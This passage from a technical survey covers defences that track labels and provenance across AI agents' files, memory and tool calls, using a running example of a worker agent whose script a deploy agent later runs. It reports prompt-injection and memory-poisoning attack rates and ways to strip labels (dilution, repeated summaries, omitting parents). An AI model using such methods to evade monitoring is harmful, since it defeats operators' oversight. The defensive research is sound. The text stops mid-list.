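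*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a shell for AI agents that protects such files when an agent writes to them. The shell labels information as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It combines the labels of the agent's conversation, every file a command opens and every website the command contacts. It stores the combined label in the extended attributes of each file the command changes, which are extra fields that the file system keeps with the file. The command cannot change these labels itself.

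Flowsh saves a command's changes in a temporary layer. After the command ends, Flowsh checks the changes against the operator's policy, then applies them or asks the user. The policy can require a trusted label for changes to settings, start-up files and Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Under such a policy, an agent that has read an untrusted web page can still edit its working files, but it needs approval to change settings, start-up files or Git hooks.

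Of the 19 attacks in Kim and colleagues' tests, 11 tried to change a file that would later run code. In every test, the attacker fully controlled the model's output once the malicious text reached it. With nobody available to approve anything, Flowsh blocked all 40 attack runs. A standard sandbox with a fixed list of protected files let three of 39 runs succeed, all by changing a code editor's settings file.

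Flowsh would not stop R, though. If W had read an untrusted page, Flowsh would label W's script as untrusted, but R runs outside Flowsh and would not check the label. If W had misunderstood its task, the script could be labeled as trusted, because the label depends on what W read, not on what W was allowed to do.

Notes in an agent's memory need similar protection. Li and colleagues describe planting false memories as tampering with a store that has no integrity protection. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes a memory in which nobody can change a stored entry or its label. The system makes a trusted copy of an untrusted entry only after it shows the user the exact text and the user accepts it. The original stays untrusted.

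### Copies and other machines

Renaming a file on the same disk normally keeps its label, because the label belongs to the file, not its name. Copying can raise the ceiling, because a copy is a new file and the process that writes it may have more authority than the original author. If a build server with permission to deploy copied W's script, the copy's ceiling would include deployment. The proof would still be correct, since the build server is the only writer of the new file, but the rule would no longer limit W's instructions to what W was allowed to do.

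To prevent this, a process must also carry forward the labels of what it reads. Flowsh does this for each command, and *Kairos* (2026) does it for a whole agent. In *Kairos*, any place the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent has already read, so the agent cannot remove a label by saving information and reading it back later. Both methods are deliberately cautious because neither can determine which input affected the output. Tracking influence through the language model is even harder.

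Files also tend to lose their labels when they move between machines. Git records whether a file is executable but does not store its extended attributes. If W added its script to a Git repository and R downloaded it on another machine, the script would arrive without its ceiling. The repository server could keep a signed record that links each version of the file to its ceiling, and R could check that record before running the file.

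Wei and Xiong call this kind of failure translation loss. In their example, permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each system does its own check correctly, but the limit to that summary and to Alice is lost. They also give a theorem that no restriction disappears across several enforcement points if each translation preserves the labels. For W's script, the file system, Git, the repository server and R would all have to preserve them.

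If one of them fails, the result depends on the default for unlabeled files. Kim and colleagues' example configuration treats these files as untrusted and readable only by the user. This is safer than treating them as harmless, but the operator would have to label many existing files before unattended work could continue.

### Labels throughout an operating system

Some research systems attach labels to everything that can carry information. HiStar (2006), a new operating system, labeled its processes and files. Flume (2007) brought similar controls to Linux. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both systems, a process or file by default keeps any label it acquires.

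These systems could be restrictive. Kim and colleagues note that Flume stops a process from reading a confidential file while the process has a public network connection open, even if it never uses the connection. Flowsh intervenes only when the process tries to send something. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the older systems relied on applications that understood the labels, and that these systems did not record which request to a language model had led to an action.

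*ContractWarden* (2026) points out that Landlock and seccomp do not automatically carry a restriction through an intermediate file. ActPlane can do this using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Labels spread when a process starts another process, runs a program, reads or writes a file, or connects to a network address. An operator can then write rules, such as one that stops any process with a certain label from using the network. ActPlane stores the labels in 64 bits, so updating them takes a single operation. Sixty-four bits are too few to list P's 200 permissions, but they would be enough to name each agent in a small team, as IFEDAC does with user accounts.

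Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 examples of agent work, some of which broke a project's rules through a script or another file. ActPlane led to the correct outcome in 75.8% of cases, compared with 48.9% for the best system that checked only tool calls. The tool-call checks missed nearly all the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking file. ActPlane slowed the agents' work by 1.9% and a large software build by up to 8.4%. But ActPlane enforces its rules on the agent's process tree, and R is outside W's tree.

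AgentLoupe follows files beyond the process tree. It assigns a unique label to each language model request and stores that label with any file the agent writes as a result. Any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In one test, an agent created a script and a scheduled job. Cron ran the script later, and AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the original request. In the other test, one session wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance, and AgentLoupe linked the instruction to a command that a later session ran.

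The delegation tokens lacked this connection between W's file and R's action. AgentLoupe records the connection but does not block anything. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues had only two case studies, so they could not say how often it misses a connection or reports a false one.

### Label creep

Labels that spread easily and rarely disappear can eventually block ordinary work. This problem, known as label creep, comes partly from imprecise tracking. Flowsh, for instance, gives each file a single label and combines the labels of everything a command reads. If a command writes a harmless file and then opens a confidential one, Flowsh marks the harmless file as confidential too. Tracking each value separately would be more precise, but it would require changes to many programs and could slow them down.

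Kim and colleagues ran 17 office and research tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. In one condition, an ideal approver allowed every harmless request and refused every attack. In the other, nobody was available, so Flowsh blocked anything that needed approval.

| Information the task used | Completed with an ideal approver | Completed with no approver |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
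| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

Almost all the difficulty came from tasks that combined untrusted and confidential information, such as reading outside messages and then using a private calendar. Without an approver, Flowsh completed 30 of 51 runs, compared with 48 for a sandbox that allowed everything and let every attack succeed.

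The ideal approver makes the other condition look better than it would in real use. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. But Flowsh asked only 1.2 times per completed task, while the permissive sandbox asked 6.7 times when it had to ask about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. People might read requests more carefully if there were fewer of them, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

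Flowsh also took longer to run. A short command took 412 to 982 milliseconds, compared with 61 to 78 in the permissive sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh ends every process when a command finishes, which prevents W from leaving a program running but also prevents starting a server and testing it with the next command.

### Argus and sensitive data

Argus, which Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, uses kernel labels for a different purpose. Its taint labels mark processes and files that may contain sensitive data, such as passwords and access keys. They spread as follows:

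- A process becomes tainted when it opens a sensitive or tainted file for reading.
- A file becomes tainted when a tainted process opens it for writing.
- Processes that a tainted process starts are tainted too.
- Taint also passes through pipes and local sockets, which programs use to send data to each other.

Taint lasts for the whole session. An agent receives the output of its commands through a pipe, so if one command reads a password file, the agent and every command it starts afterwards become tainted. This is a precaution in case the model copies the password into a later command.

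Argus works out what the user has authorized from the user's request, and ignores text that the agent finds later. A tainted process may send data without review only to destinations that come from that request. For other destinations, including those on the operator's general list of approved sites, Argus pauses the process while a second language model reviews the action. If that model rejects the action, Argus stops the process and lets the agent continue with its task.

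Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark with 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. The agents ran real commands, and a separate check was used to find evidence that each attack had worked. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
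|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

Argus helped with every model, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. It worked best on attacks that ran unusual commands or stole credentials. More than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary work, such as reading a file or making a web request, still succeeded with every model except Claude Opus 4.7. Against those attacks, Argus depends heavily on the second model's judgment, so it does not give the kind of guarantee a proof about labels can.

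Attaching Argus to an agent takes about 21 milliseconds. Kashyap and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, but the 21 milliseconds cover only the start of a session. They do not report how much Argus slows file access or how long a paused process waits for the reviewing model.

Argus runs only on Linux and follows a single process tree. It cannot connect the actions of separate agents that communicate through shared storage, which is how W affects R. Even if it followed several trees, it would not stop the deployment, because its labels track where secrets may go, not how much authority a file's writer had. Argus would not taint W's script unless W had read something sensitive first, even though the script would have a low authority ceiling. It would taint a password file that the operator wrote, which would have a high ceiling. Kashyap and colleagues also exclude attacks that use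 only permitted operations, such as putting incorrect content in a file that the user asked the agent to edit, and W has permission to write its script at 10:05.

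## Tracking influence through a language model

Argus and similar systems can record that an agent read a file and later wrote a script, but they can't determine whether the file affected the script, because any effect would have occurred inside a language model. If a system treats the script as unaffected, an agent with more authority can turn restricted instructions into an unrestricted program.

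Suppose the operator adopts authority ceilings and adds a maintenance agent, M, which may write release scripts and deploy software. At 10:05, W saves a note in scripts/ that lists the files for the next release and says the tests are slow and no longer needed. The note's ceiling is W's 110 permissions. At 14:00, M reads the note and writes a new release script that leaves out the tests. Only M has written to the new file, so the file's ceiling includes deployment. At 02:00, R runs the script and deploys untested software.

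### Why ordinary taint tracking fails

Ordinary taint tracking labels values and follows them through a program's memory. If a program reads a password, adds it to a message and sends the message, each operation passes the password's label on to its result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't work for agents. A model can paraphrase, summarize or translate what it reads, so that none of the original wording remains. It can use a text only to decide which tool to call, and then the text may not appear in the call. It can also save something in memory and use it days later in another session.

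W's note caused M's script to leave out the tests. The script need not repeat any wording from the note's advice, and no line in it shows that the tests are missing because of W.

Tracking the model's own arithmetic doesn't help either, because a tracker that followed each operation exactly would label every output with every input. A model calculates each new word from numbers that represent the text before it. The part of the calculation that moves information from one word to another is called attention, and *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it draws on every input at least a little.

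### One script and three methods

When M writes its script, its context contains the operator's request, the current release script, a style guide and W's note. The operator wrote all of these except the note.

The simplest method applies every restriction in M's context to M's output. The new script correctly gets the note's ceiling, so at 02:00 it can read files but can't deploy. But at 14:10 M also corrects a server address in another release script. That script loses its permission to deploy too, because W's note is still in M's context, even though the note has nothing to do with the correction.

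Another method fixes the plan before any model reads restricted text. A planning model sees only the operator's request and produces a list of steps: run the tests, package the files listed in W's note, and deploy. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the note and returns the list of files. The note can't remove the tests because they are already in the plan. The list of files keeps W's label, and a policy determines whether a deployment script may use it. The method works less well if the operator asks M to improve the script using W's advice. The model that reads the note then has to write part of the script, and that part keeps the note's restriction.

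A system can also estimate how much each input affected the output. Suppose it scores the request at 0.9, the current script at 0.8, W's note at 0.4 and the style guide at 0.1, and ignores anything below 0.3. The note is above the threshold, so M's new script keeps its restriction. For the correction at 14:10, the note scores only 0.05, so the corrected script can still deploy. But if the threshold were 0.5, M's new script would lose the restriction and R would deploy untested software.

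| Method | New script without tests | Unrelated correction at 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Label everything in context | Restricted | Restricted unnecessarily |
| Plan before reading | The tests stay in; anything taken from the note is restricted | Unrestricted |
| Estimate influence | Restricted if the note's score is above the threshold | Unrestricted if the note's score is below it |

### How context-wide labels accumulate

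In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated groups of agents that combine labels and never remove them. The simulation did not use a language model. In most experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labeled information kept the label for the rest of the task, even if it only passed the information on. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

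When four of 20 calls were sensitive, using a central coordinator raised the share of labeled calls by about five percentage points compared with directly connecting the agents that needed to communicate. The coordinator picks up every label that reaches it and passes it on to the agents it contacts later. P would do the same if it coordinated several workers.

Labels spread less when more agents shared the work, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also helped. But labels still spread under the best arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design can't replace a way to remove labels. Their measure counts calls that a policy might block, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

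### CaMeL, FIDES and a later design

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the plan before reading untrusted data. One model takes the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy before making it.

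*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox. In a sandbox that allows email, a misled agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can refuse to send the message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

In the 2025 tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Much of the difficulty with such designs comes from tasks whose correct steps depend on a document's contents.

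FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in May 2025, lets the planning model keep making decisions during the task. It labels each variable for secrecy and trustworthiness. It can hide a tool's result in a variable, so that the planner can pass the result to another tool without reading it. If the planner needs to see the contents, FIDES can reveal them, and their labels then apply to the planner's context. M could therefore move W's note to another directory without becoming restricted, but it couldn't follow the note's advice without reading it.

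Later papers disagree about how FIDES enforces its policies. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) claims that a language model enforces them, which would let an attacker confuse the model. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes the policies as deterministic, as Costa and colleagues did.

*SPA* (2026) applies planning before reading to agents that keep information between requests. It tracks labels through each step of the plan, starting with those on any stored data. When a model reads untrusted text, its output inherits the labels of everything the model was given. SPA also labels decisions. Suppose M's plan is to run a shorter set of tests if W's note describes the tests as slow. Every step that depends on this condition inherits the note's label, even if it uses none of the note's text. SPA can therefore track influence that doesn't show in the wording, provided the decision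 is an explicit part of the plan.

The evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES provide little evidence about scripts that run later, because they used AgentDojo, which doesn't test code that an agent writes and a separate program later runs. Ouyang and Hou checked all 97 of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and found none that continued into another session.

### Estimating influence from the model's attention

Xu and colleagues built Sightline to estimate which inputs affected an output. They designed it for programs that insert data, such as a question and a document, into a prompt and then use the model's reply. In prompts from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12–14% of the inputs did not affect the output. Labeling everything is therefore wrong for only about one input in eight in a single call. These errors become serious when an agent makes many calls and each passes its unnecessary labels to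 the next.

Removing an input and checking whether the output changes can miss the input's influence if another input contains the same information. For example, if the style guide also contains an instruction to skip the tests, removing W's note might change nothing, even though M had used it. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a text that the model had used. The removal test then ranked the original text above an irrelevant one only 54–69% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Sightline ranked them correctly at least 99% of the time.

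Other methods measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in an input. This measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the word it produced. If p is 0.999, the factor is 0.001, so an input that completely determines the answer can appear to have almost no influence.

Sightline records how strongly each part of the model attends to each input. A classifier trained on labeled examples then separates the inputs the model used from those it only read. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention. They also prove that a model can attend strongly to an input without using it, and that an input that receives very little attention can still decide the output, which limits how far attention can be relied on to track influence.

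No cutoff is completely safe, so Sightline uses examples to set one that misses, on average, a chosen share of real influences. With a target of 1%, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Each estimate took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. If the company that runs a model doesn't reveal the model's attention, Sightline can run the recorded text through an open model with about the same accuracy.

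### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues presented in April 2026, looks for influence after an agent has finished. It uses the agent's log to build a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email or writing a file, it goes through the untrusted texts that could have reached it:

1. It looks for an exact marker that it added to the text earlier, then for shared wording.
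2. If it finds neither, it compares meanings, first for the whole text and then for short sections of it.
3. If there is still no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action with a neutral text in place of the untrusted one.

The last check could catch M's omission, because M would probably have kept the tests if W's note had been blank. NeuroTaint also saves its labels with an agent's memories and restores the labels when a later session retrieves those memories.

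The researchers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text influences a sensitive action. The researchers also ran FIDES on TaintBench.

| Result on TaintBench | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording found | 60 of 60 | 45 of 60 |
| Meaning kept through several rewrites | 35 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
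| Influence across sessions or agents | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| False alarms | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |

Overall, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real influences, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. The cross-session result is especially useful for agents with memory.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, whose purpose is to block forbidden flows while an agent runs. As tested here, it raised an alarm largely because a route existed from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which may mean the setup didn't recognize their tools. The two systems performed almost identically on InjecAgent, the set of simulated attacks that Muruaga also used.

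NeuroTaint also raised false alarms in all 14 TaintBench scenarios where the output is about the same topic as an untrusted text but doesn't depend on it. Most files in a code repository concern the same software, so comparing meanings could produce many false alarms there.

An audit after the fact is normally too late to prevent harm, but a delayed script leaves time for one. M writes its script at 14:00 and R runs it at 02:00, so NeuroTaint, which takes an average of 0.25 seconds for each recorded run, could check M's work long before R runs the script. R would still need to look up the result and refuse the file. TaintBench doesn't test this step, because the agent itself performs the sensitive actions, including writing files and running code, and no separate program later runs a script that the agent wrote.

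### MemLineage

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, records the ancestry of each entry in an agent's memory. It signs each entry with the writer's key and adds it to a log in which any later change is detectable. Each entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries in the model's context when the model wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight w between 0 and 1 that represents how much it influenced the new entry.

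Every entry has a level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (from an outside source). A new entry takes the least trusted level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

level(c) = max { level(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

This is similar to Biba's low-water mark, except that it ignores weak influences. Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry is untrusted if it descends from an untrusted entry and every weight on the path between them exceeds τ. Before a sensitive action, the system checks the levels of the memories that influenced it. Signatures alone wouldn't be enough, because M's summary of W's note would have a valid signature from M.

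The guarantee depends on the weights. MemLineage can set them all to 1, which amounts to labeling everything, or get them from a second model or from attention. Ouyang and Hou work through a case in which the second model becomes less confident with each summary. The weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

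With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. MemLineage then treats the entry as fully trusted, because it has no parent above the threshold. This default is permissive for security, since the system trusts an entry when it lacks evidence about the entry's origin, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. An operator can change the default.

The main test used scripted agents and three kinds of memory attack. All three succeeded without a defense, two succeeded against signatures alone, and none succeeded against MemLineage. Every weight in the test was 1, so the result supports context-wide labels but provides little evidence about estimated ones.

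Tests with real models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%. In six AgentDojo banking cases, using an agent designed to trust instructions in tool output, all six attacks succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with MemLineage.

Saving an entry takes only about 0.21 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries takes about 0.72 milliseconds. Using a second model to set the weights adds a model call for each new entry.

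The tests involve actions that the agent requests through a tool, such as payments, emails, file access and web requests. None of them has another program run code that the agent wrote. MemLineage also wouldn't cover M's script unless the operator treated scripts as memory entries and made R check them.

### AgentCap

Tracking where information came from doesn't determine what an agent may do with it. In November, *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) presented AgentCap, a system that combines this tracking with control over the agent's actions. Software outside the model checks each tool call and, if the call passes, issues a signed token for that action. In one example, the token allows a single payment within 30 seconds. An agent may delegate its token within the same session, with permissions that can be narrowed but not widened.

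Before issuing a token, AgentCap checks where important details came from. For a payment, the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If it appears only in an untrusted document, AgentCap refuses the payment.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% |
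| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, task completion on AgentDojo fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, each measured in a single run. Suresh and Gao fixed the policies before testing, but wrote them from the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions. An operator would seldom know an agent's future tasks so well. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used details the policy had not marked as important, or text from a source it had not labeled.

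The origin check works for account numbers and passwords, which either appear in a trusted source or don't. A new script is harder to check because most of its text doesn't appear in any source. AgentCap could limit M to writing one file, but comparing values would not reveal that W's note had led M to leave out the tests.

Suresh and Gao did not test code that an agent writes and another program runs. They leave tracking through stored memory and across sessions to future work. Tracking influence through R's run at 02:00 would require both kinds of tracking and a check on the program that runs the file.

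### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) includes data labels in each grant, along with the holder, the purpose, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may delegate. Each new grant must stay within the one it came from on every point. An agent may send data only if its grant covers the data's labels and the destination, and if nobody has revoked any grant further up the chain.

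The combination catches misuse that a list of approved destinations misses. In five tests, an agent tried to act after someone had canceled its task. In another five, it tried to send the wrong data to an approved destination. The list allowed all ten actions, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in the main benchmark, which covers five office workflows. The researchers acknowledge that this mostly confirms that the software enforces its own rules, since each attack requested something the grant didn't allow. In longer conversations with the model Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent, which was allowed to post public comments, put the secret in one.

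Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor that ignores the content of messages can avoid this limit. If the monitor allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one that contains a secret but has the same sender, purpose, declared labels and destination, because it cannot tell the two comments apart.

For the same reason, a monitor that ignores contents can't let W write harmless files to scripts/ and refuse one that causes a deployment.

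DelegateGuard also depends on correct labels and grants. In some tests, the untrusted agent declared its own labels and could omit them. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded.

Again, no test includes a program running code that an agent wrote. The code-review workflow ends with a comment, and DelegateGuard controls only actions that pass through it. The gap extends beyond these systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that covered the whole chain of provenance.

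### Too many labels or missed influence

The main objection to conservative labels is that they soon restrict everything. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 scripted cases of legitimate actions in which the agent's context contained both trusted and untrusted information. A rule that labeled the whole context blocked all 13 actions, while a rule that checked the origin of each important detail allowed nine. The second rule sometimes replaced an attacker's value with a trusted one before allowing the action, and it blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

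Xu and colleagues tested Sightline's estimates by replaying 120 steps from AgentDojo tasks in which an agent was under attack. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. When a policy used Sightline's labels to block risky actions, none of the 34 attacks succeeded.

Defenders of conservative labels can reply that small errors add up. If each model call had an independent 3.9% chance of losing a label, the label would remain after ten calls only about 67% of the time. Sightline's error rate is also an average over cases similar to those used to set its threshold, so it may not hold for unusual cases that an attacker looks for.

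Ouyang and Hou show three ways to exploit the estimated weights in MemLineage. An agent can save an entry without naming its untrusted parent, or mix the untrusted text with enough trusted material to push its weight below the threshold. Repeated summaries can have the same effect. All three worked against the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but one also blocked one of four ordinary workflows.

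*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each input. This would preserve more detail for an investigator, but R still has to either deploy or refuse, so someone must choose a threshold.

The better choice depends on how the output will be used. If M writes a summary for a colleague, an estimate is probably good enough, because a missed label may do little harm. For a script that R will run with permission to deploy, I favor the context-wide label, because an unnecessary restriction only delays a release, while a missed one can let R deploy harmful software. The operator can reduce these delays by having M write release scripts in a fresh session that never loads W's notes, so that the label restricts only scripts M writes after reading something restricted.

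## Lifting a restriction after review

Suppose P asked W to write the script that releases the software. Under the ceiling rule, R could run W's script at 02:00, but the script could not deploy anything, so it could not release the software. The operator could give W permission to deploy, but W could then deploy anything until 10:15. It is safer to leave W's permissions alone and let someone lift the restriction on this one script after checking it.

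Lifting a restriction in this way is called endorsement. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, define it as "treating information as more trustworthy than information that has influenced it." They note that most systems for controlling information flow have a way to loosen their labels, which would otherwise be too restrictive for real use. A system with such an exception loses its strict guarantee, and its security then depends on who can use the exception and for what.

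### What an endorsement must specify

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for releasing secrets by what a program releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. They suggest asking the same questions about endorsement. For W's script, the answers might be:

| Part of the endorsement | For W's script |
|---|---|
| Approver | A release manager whom the operator has authorized |
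| Content | The exact script and every file it loads |
| Effects | Deploying the software |
| Runner | R only |
| Expiry | 03:00 that night |

Let E be the effects that the endorsement allows. If the content, runner and time all match, the script starts with

authority(new process) = authority(runner) ∩ (ceiling(f) ∪ E)

R has 101 permissions, 100 to read files and one to deploy. Without an endorsement, the script gets only the 100 read permissions, because W's ceiling doesn't include deploying. An endorsement adds the deploy permission, but it can never give the script a permission that R lacks. The endorsement doesn't change the file's own ceiling, so the script can no longer deploy once the endorsement expires or someone edits the file.

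Review makes the guarantee weaker but more useful. A script still can't cause an effect that one of its writers lacked permission for, unless an authorized approver allowed that effect for the script's exact content.

The right to endorse deployments gives almost as much power as permission to deploy. If P had it, P could write any script, endorse it and wait for R to run it. The operator should therefore give this right only to someone already entitled to cause a deployment.

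Wei and Xiong also require authority for endorsement, and their grants can include "review approved" as an obligation. For W's script, that obligation belongs in R's grant, because W's grant covers only writing the script. In their model, an item's role depends on its source, not its content. Writing "approved by the operator" in a comment in W's script would therefore not affect the check.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

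In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a model of integrity based on how businesses prevent fraud and mistakes in their accounts. It separates constrained data, which the system protects, from unconstrained data, such as anything a user types in. Only certified procedures may change constrained data. The system also keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data.

Under one of their rules, a procedure that accepts unconstrained data must either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, and someone must certify that it does this for every possible input. In the team's case, W's script is unconstrained, an approved release is constrained, and R may run only approved releases.

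A procedure that accepts arbitrary scripts would be very hard to certify, because no general method predicts everything a script will do. But a procedure may reject any submission, so the operator could have it reject all scripts and accept only a list of files to package. The procedure would check that each file W lists exists and comes from an allowed directory, and R's own code would then run the tests and deploy. Nobody would need to review each list, but W could no longer change how the release works.

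If the team wants W to write new release logic, a person has to judge that logic. The operator can then certify the review process, including who reviews the script and what they see, but not that the reviewer will be right.

Clark and Wilson also require that whoever certifies a procedure cannot run it, so the person who sets the team's approval rules should not also approve scripts. They require each procedure to record enough in a permanent log to reconstruct what it did.

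### Keeping W out of the decision

A review is of little use if W can influence how it works. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) studies this problem for the release of secrets. In its example, a program copies a secret to a public place if a switch is on. An attacker who can set the switch controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can replace the secret controls what it releases. The release is robust if attackers can do neither. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches.

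Sabelfeld and Sands propose a similar condition, robust endorsement, under which untrusted data must not influence the decision to endorse. Taken literally, this would rule out reviewing W's script, because the script is untrusted and the reviewer's decision depends on it. A practical version would let the script affect the decision but stop W from choosing the reviewer, the criteria, the tests or the runner.

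Even this version is easy to break by accident. Suppose a service endorses any release script that passes the test suite, and the file that starts the test suite is also in scripts/. W can then change both the script and the test it has to pass without exceeding its grant. The operator would have to move the test files somewhere neither W nor P can write.

Myers and colleagues also define a weaker condition, qualified robustness, which lets untrusted data influence a release once a program has endorsed that data. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) expresses a similar idea by leaving endorsed attacks out of its test. These conditions can limit W's influence to what the reviewer endorsed, but they don't show that the reviewer made a good decision. If the reviewer endorsed the script but not a settings file it loads, any influence through that file would still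 be a violation.

Cecchetti and colleagues found another gap and illustrated it with a sealed-bid auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but he can submit a bid defined as Alice's plus one. If the auctioneer endorses it, Bob always wins. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen.

The same thing could happen if W writes a template and a trusted service fills in values that W cannot read, including R's deployment key. If the reviewer endorses the completed file, W has chosen where the key will go without seeing it, and the release might publish the key. Under transparent endorsement, the reviewer could endorse the template but not the completed file.

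### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Software companies already have tools they could use for these approvals. The simplest is a content hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. With a good hash function, changing even one character gives a different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is impractical. In code signing, someone signs the hash with a private key, much as P signs W's token.

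A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this content. It doesn't show that the signer read the script, that nobody had stolen the key, or that the script is safe to run. If W signed its own script, R could confirm that the script came from W but would deploy the same software as before.

An attestation is a signed claim about software, such as how someone built it or who reviewed it. in-toto, an open-source project, defines a widely used format for attestations. Each statement in this format contains the hashes of the files it covers, the type of claim and the claim itself. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, programs match a statement to a file only by hash, and the file's name is optional. If a statement lists several hashes for the same file, one match is enough. R should therefore accept only hash functions that the operator still considers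 secure, or an attacker could exploit the weakest.

The statement format is at version 1.0. GitLab's *Go*, a request to update a software dependency, lists release 1.2.0 of the wider framework. The framework is still under development, according to in-toto.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between its source code and its users. Version 1.2 restored a set of levels for source code, called the Source track, alongside those for building software:

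| Level | Build track | Source track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record how the package was built | Use a version control system |
| 2 | Have a hosted build platform sign the record | Preserve the history and record how each version came about |
| 3 | Protect the platform against tampering during the build | Enforce the organization's own rules continuously |
| 4 | No such level | Have two trusted people agree to every change to protected branches |

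The Source track matters more for W's file, because R runs the script directly. A high build level would show that a package came from a particular version of the source, but the package would still contain W's mistakes. SLSA does not assess whether developers wrote the code securely.

SLSA recommends checking explicit attestations instead of relying on access settings, which it describes as almost impossible to get right and keep right, partly because of confused deputies. In this team, R could still check an attestation if a mistake in the settings let W write to a protected directory.

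At 02:00, R would need to do the following:

1. Compute the hashes of the script and everything it loads.
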